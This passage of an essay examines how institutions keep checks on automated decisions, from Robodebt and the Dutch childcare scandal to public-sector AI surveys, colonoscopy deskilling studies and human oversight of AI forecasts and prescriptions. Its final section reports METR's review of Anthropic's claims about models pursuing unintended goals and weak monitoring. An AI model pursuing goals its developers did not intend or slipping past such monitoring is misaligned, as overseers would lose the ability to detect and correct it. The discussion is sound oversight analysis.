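Courts, watchdogs, journalists and politicians eventually stopped both schemes, so the wider state kept some ability to correct itself even when the agencies didn't. But stopping them took more than four years in Australia and even longer in the Netherlands. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists four official bodies, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, that did not effectively hinder Robodebt. The Australian Government later acknowledged that such checks should have ended it long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

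The tribunal reached the right answer, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, and because the government didn't appeal against them, no higher court considered the question. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, also had her debt cancelled, but her lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid continued the case and the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. Stopping the scheme therefore depended on a publicly funded legal service that would pursue a case after its client had got her money back.

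Dutch parents depended even more on particular people. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented many of the families from the Eindhoven childminding agency. The National Ombudsman supported them in a 2017 report. The same year, a lawyer at the tax authority advised her superiors that the families deserved compensation, but the authority didn't pay. Two journalists, Jan Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule it had previously upheld.

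Outsiders could do this because they had legal rights to challenge decisions, obtain records and ask ministers questions. They also had to understand the calculation, and Whiteford could work out what was wrong with Robodebt from the outside because it was simple arithmetic. The Royal Commission could establish who had known what only because officials had written it down and the law obliged them to hand it over. The government produced more than 958,000 documents.

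A change of government also helped in Australia. The party that had opposed Robodebt won the 2022 election and set up the Royal Commission within months. If both main parties had supported the scheme, the courts might still have ended it, but the public would probably know far less about how it happened. No one can count the smaller automated mistakes that never reached a persistent lawyer or journalist.

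The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) tried to make the correction of errors depend less on luck. It recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions, that public servants have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that frontline staff have better ways to report problems. It also wanted a body with power to audit automated decisions. The government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle. Formal rules may not be enough, as the nurses' exempt days showed, and these reforms will be tested most when an audit threatens a saving that a minister has already announced.

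### How much carries over to current AI

These were simple systems. The Indian machines printed a time or compared a fingerprint. Robodebt applied fixed rules, and its central calculation needed only division. The Dutch model learned from data but produced only a risk score. None of them could read a claimant's letter or explain a decision in words, tasks that officials now use generative AI to help with.

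Current AI therefore wouldn't have to repeat Robodebt's mistake. A language model could read payslips, identify that a student had worked for only half the year, and draft a question to the employer. Compliance officers did much of this work before 2015, and AI might have made it cheap enough to do for every file. In a well-run agency, AI could restore a check that earlier software had removed.

The pressure to save money applies more directly to AI. Robodebt's designers wanted staff to spend as little time as possible on each case, and an agency that buys AI for the same reason will be tempted to let it decide cases in which nobody replies. A better system would make errors less often, but it might also cover many more people. If 1% of decisions are wrong, an agency that makes 20,000 a year harms 200 people, while one that makes a million harms 10,000. With a lower error rate, the people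 harmed would also be a smaller share of everyone affected, so officials might find it easier to dismiss them as exceptions.

AI could also make the Dutch problem worse. One agency may act on facts from a summary that an AI system wrote for another agency, and a mistaken sentence in a summary is harder to trace than a wrong number in a database. But a capable AI agent could also follow a family's case through several agencies and show an official where the error began, though someone would still need the authority to correct it everywhere.

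Outsiders would find current AI much harder to check than Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and a single page would have exposed Robodebt's flaw. Publishing the billions of numbers inside a language model wouldn't show a claimant why the model had rejected her claim, and an explanation it wrote afterwards might not give the real reason. An agency could instead keep the evidence behind each decision and regularly have trained staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. This would reveal some of the system's errors and keep the staff in practice, provided the agency still employed people who knew how to decide a case.

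## What surveys and workplace records show about AI in institutions now

An agency that wants to compare its staff's decisions with and without AI has to know who is using it. Many public bodies probably don't know, because workers often started using AI before their employers introduced it.

### Use that managers don't see

In March 2025, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (November 2026). In the UK, 55% had used generative AI at work, up from 22% in the team's 2023 survey. Use has probably risen since the 2025 survey.

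| Region | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI | Minimum share of users whose organisation hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 55% | 36% | 35% |
| United States | 70% | 32% | 54% |
| EU | 65% | 19% | 71% |
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Of every 100 EU workers, 65 had used generative AI and 19 said their organisation had adopted AI. Even if all 19 were among the 65 users, at least 46 users worked for organisations that, as far as they knew, had not adopted AI.

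The respondents take paid surveys online and probably use AI more than their colleagues do. The survey was in English everywhere, and the researchers didn't weight the answers to match each country's workforce. About 41% of the EU respondents were under 30, compared with 12% of the British ones, and younger workers use AI more. This age difference could explain nearly half the gap between 65% and 55%. The gap between workers and their organisations is more reliable because the same people answered both questions, although some may not know what their employer has adopted.

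Most of the use was office work. More than 70% of users wrote emails with AI and over half used it to read or edit documents, while direct work with the public was the least common use. Official guidance had reached few of them. The British government published a framework for generative AI in January 2024, but only 8% of British respondents had heard of it. (So had 9% of the Americans, or so they said, which suggests that even 8% may be too high.)

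When managers don't see staff using AI, they can't easily tell what staff can do without it. Hidden use can even spoil a withdrawal test. Suppose an office with 20 caseworkers switches off its official AI system for a day to see how they manage. If 13 of them quietly use a chatbot on their phones, the office will look more capable than it is.

However, managers who don't know about AI use can't have cut jobs or training because of it. Hidden use may therefore reduce how much practice people get without yet affecting budgets. Like the pumps in Tamil Nadu, it spreads without any official decision.

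*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research service, draws on interviews with 31 people in eight administrations, including the city of Copenhagen and Norway's welfare agency. Many found their official tools less capable than commercial ones, and some had no official tool. One data scientist admitted to having become "very dependent" on AI, and others feared losing touch with how the work is done.

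The interviewees also hoped AI would add capacity in offices where staff change often, by preserving knowledge that would otherwise be lost when people leave. A new employee could ask the AI why a rule exists instead of searching for the one colleague who remembers. This would help most if staff also kept the original records, so they could check the AI's answers. The interviewees already had experience with generative AI, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these hopes and fears are.

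### What the trials counted

Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 British government employees used Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, from 30 September to 31 December 2024. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*.

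If that figure is right, the saving is about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day, or the working time of about 1,170 full-time staff across 20,000 people. The effect on capacity depends on whether departments use that time for something else or cut jobs, and a three-month trial ends before most of them would have to decide. Some of the time may go on extra work. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 29% of users said that generative AI had increased what their employers expected of them, and in South Africa more than half said so.

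A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) listed the trial's four aims, which were to find out whether AI improved satisfaction and the quality of work, and whether it reduced effort and time spent on routine tasks. None of the aims was to find out how well staff could work without it afterwards. The 82% who didn't want to go back may have found the tool useful, become dependent on it, or both. It would have been easy to give some staff a few ordinary tasks without Copilot before the trial and again at the end.

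*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) reports larger gains in two offices in Brazil's Federal District. After staff took a course on using AI, average processing time fell by 18% in a health department's internal control office and by 50% in a similar unit of another department. This is weak evidence that the course caused the gains, because Gomes taught the course and managed both units, and there were no comparison offices.

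Many of the health office's staff had trained in health but had to write legal documents. AI may have added capacity by letting them do work for which the office had never had enough lawyers. But staff without legal training may find it hard to notice a plausible legal mistake. The second unit required a person to review every AI-assisted draft in three steps before sending it out. How well this protects the public depends on how well the reviewers know the law.

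*AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) used employment records to study American federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. It gave each occupation a fixed score for how far AI could in principle affect it, then averaged the scores across each agency's staff. When an agency's average rose by 0.1, the share of experts among its staff rose by about 2 percentage points and the share of routine workers fell by about 2 points.

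Because each job's score is fixed, an agency's average can rise only if its mix of jobs changes. Suppose professional jobs score 0.8 and clerical jobs score 0.3. An agency of 100 people that replaces 10 clerks with 10 professionals raises its average by 0.05, whether or not it has any AI. A higher average therefore doesn't show that AI is replacing clerks or making experts more valuable. Pieroni and Rossello Roig acknowledge this and do not claim that AI caused the changes.

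### Doctors who worked without AI again

The most direct measurements of skill come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

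*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the AI switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

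The overall adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

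AI wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods the study compared. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme, which let the four centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The doctors may have been busier, or the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

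The study's results with AI add to these doubts. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% earlier without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own detection had declined and the AI made up for part of the loss. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection, with or without AI. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

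*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study. Two later studies measured the same thing and found no decline.

| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Detection before AI | Detection without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | On days when the AI was off | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | After the trial removed the AI | 28.3% | 27.2% |
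| Norway, less experienced doctors | After the trial removed the AI | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| Japan | In examination rooms without AI | – | No decline over three years |

The Norwegian trial is the closest thing to a full withdrawal test of AI at work. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first stage and the last. (The trial counted growths of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.)

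This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had been practising for well over a year by the last stage, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. Some also did very few examinations in that stage.

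Both results could be correct, because the two studies tested different situations. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may affect doctors while they are still using it on other days, and that the effect may fade once it has gone. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully on a day without boxes, yet recover the old habit within weeks. That would be complacency more than lost skill, and a hospital would need to worry mainly about the first days after a failure. (Yuichi Mori, an endoscopy researcher, worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival camps.)

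The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms and tracked detection in all of them. It covered 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same. However, patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, and doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years.

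Beginners may even gain skill from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, but it suggests that a good tool can teach as well as replace practice. Together, these studies make it doubtful that a few months of AI use causes a large and lasting loss of this skill, but they provide little evidence about the effects of ten years of use.

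### Skilled doctors and capable hospitals

A hospital's capacity could grow while its doctors' unaided skill declines. Suppose a hospital finds adenomas in 28% of its colonoscopies, then installs an AI system that raises detection to 31% but lowers the doctors' unaided rate to 22%.

| Situation | Patients with an adenoma found, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No AI, doctors at their old level | 280 |
| AI working all year | 310 |
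| AI out of action for 2% of examinations | 308 |
| AI out of action all year | 220 |

Short breakdowns hardly matter here, although every doctor has become worse at working alone. The hospital would do worse than before only if the AI were unavailable for about a third of the year. It might face a greater danger if the AI kept running but slowly became less accurate, for example after the hospital changed cameras, and nobody noticed.

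A hospital's record-keeping, as well as its doctors, affects whether anyone notices that an AI tool isn't helping. Stanford measures how often each doctor finds adenomas and how long they spend looking, and it helps those who do badly. When its endoscopy unit tried an AI system for three months, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, so the unit stopped using it. A hospital with equally good doctors but no such records might have kept paying for the system.

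Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They list a doctor's declining diagnostic ability as a risk to the individual, and a department rearranging its work around AI with less human oversight as a risk to the institution. Either can happen without the other. Robodebt, for example, went ahead even though the government's own lawyers had seen the flaw.

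Some remedies for lost skill are also hard for one person to arrange alone. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. A single doctor can hardly organize this, because someone has to set aside the time, accept slower work and decide what to do about poor results.

### Four ways of keeping people involved

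In four cases from 2025 and 2026, institutions divided work between people and AI or tried to check what AI had done. The cases involve hurricane forecasts in the United States, acne prescriptions in Utah, papers for a computer science conference, and an outside review of an AI company's safety claims.

| Case | What people still do | When a mistake is likely to show | Who can change course |
|---|---|---|---|
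| Hurricane forecasts | Issue every official forecast | Within days | The forecasters themselves |
| Acne prescriptions | Review a shrinking share of prescriptions | Within weeks, if a patient or doctor notices | The company and the state |
| Conference papers | Explain and judge the work | After months or years, unless a computer can check the proof | The conference's committee |
| AI safety review | Judge the company's evidence | Perhaps only after serious harm | Mainly the company |

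The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, but its forecasters still issue the official forecasts. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts a storm three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Forecasters get unusually good feedback on whether to trust the model because they can soon compare its forecasts and their own with what each storm did.

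By early September 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the hurricane center's official forecasts that season, by as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead, according to hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). Forecasters who copied the model would have made smaller errors, but they would also have had less practice judging storms themselves. The center could keep both the accuracy and the practice by having forecasters write down their own predictions before they see the AI's, then publishing whichever combination has worked best. People would still have to decide which towns to warn and how to explain the uncertainty.

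In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health, a medical company, can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Doctors check less of the system's work as the number of patients grows. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

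These stages can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, a doctor who recognises every mistake has a 63% chance of finding at least one among the first 100 patients and a 99% chance by the 500th. If the rate is one patient in 1,000, the chances are only 10% and 39%. A doctor who then checked 20 patients a week would need about a year, on average, to find one.

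For acne this may be acceptable. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and plenty of Utah doctors still treat acne in the ordinary way. The same stages would be much riskier for a drug that could kill someone, and riskier too if officials treated reaching the 500th patient as proof of safety, much as malaria managers relied on fixed case numbers.

AI has changed the work of reviewers at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, although the conference didn't choose to rely on it. STOC received about 800 papers for each of its previous two editions, while its public list for 2027, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (November 2026), showed 1,665. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it.

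Reviewers' time is a shared resource, and each author gains by using more of it. The committee responded much as a well-run irrigation group might, by limiting each author to five papers, making submissions public with the authors' names, and requiring a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. The limit rations reviewers' time, and publishing names puts authors' reputations at risk. The video is meant to show that the author understands the paper, which a good paper used to show by itself.

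The committee could evidently still notice a problem and change its rules quickly. It is less clear whether it can carry out the new rules, because the number of papers has doubled anyway. Reviewers may use AI too, which could help them cope or leave them approving papers that neither they nor the authors fully understand. It would be useful to question a few authors in person and check whether the videos had predicted who could answer. Some theory researchers have reached a similar conclusion about hiring. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

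In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. METR had expert reviewers but limited evidence. Its best guess was that Anthropic's claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The review called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

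METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples left out of the public version of the report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outside reviewers can correct that impression only if a company shows them what it leaves out. METR, unlike the Royal Commission that obtained the Robodebt documents, can't force a company to do so.

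METR's agreement will also become less reassuring as AI improves, because it rests mostly on what the models can't yet do. To reach the same conclusion about a more capable model, METR would need better evidence about the safeguards, which would require more access and people who can interpret what they see. A hurricane forecaster who trusts the wrong model finds out within a week, but METR's reviewers might keep getting reassuring results from an unsound method until something went badly wrong.
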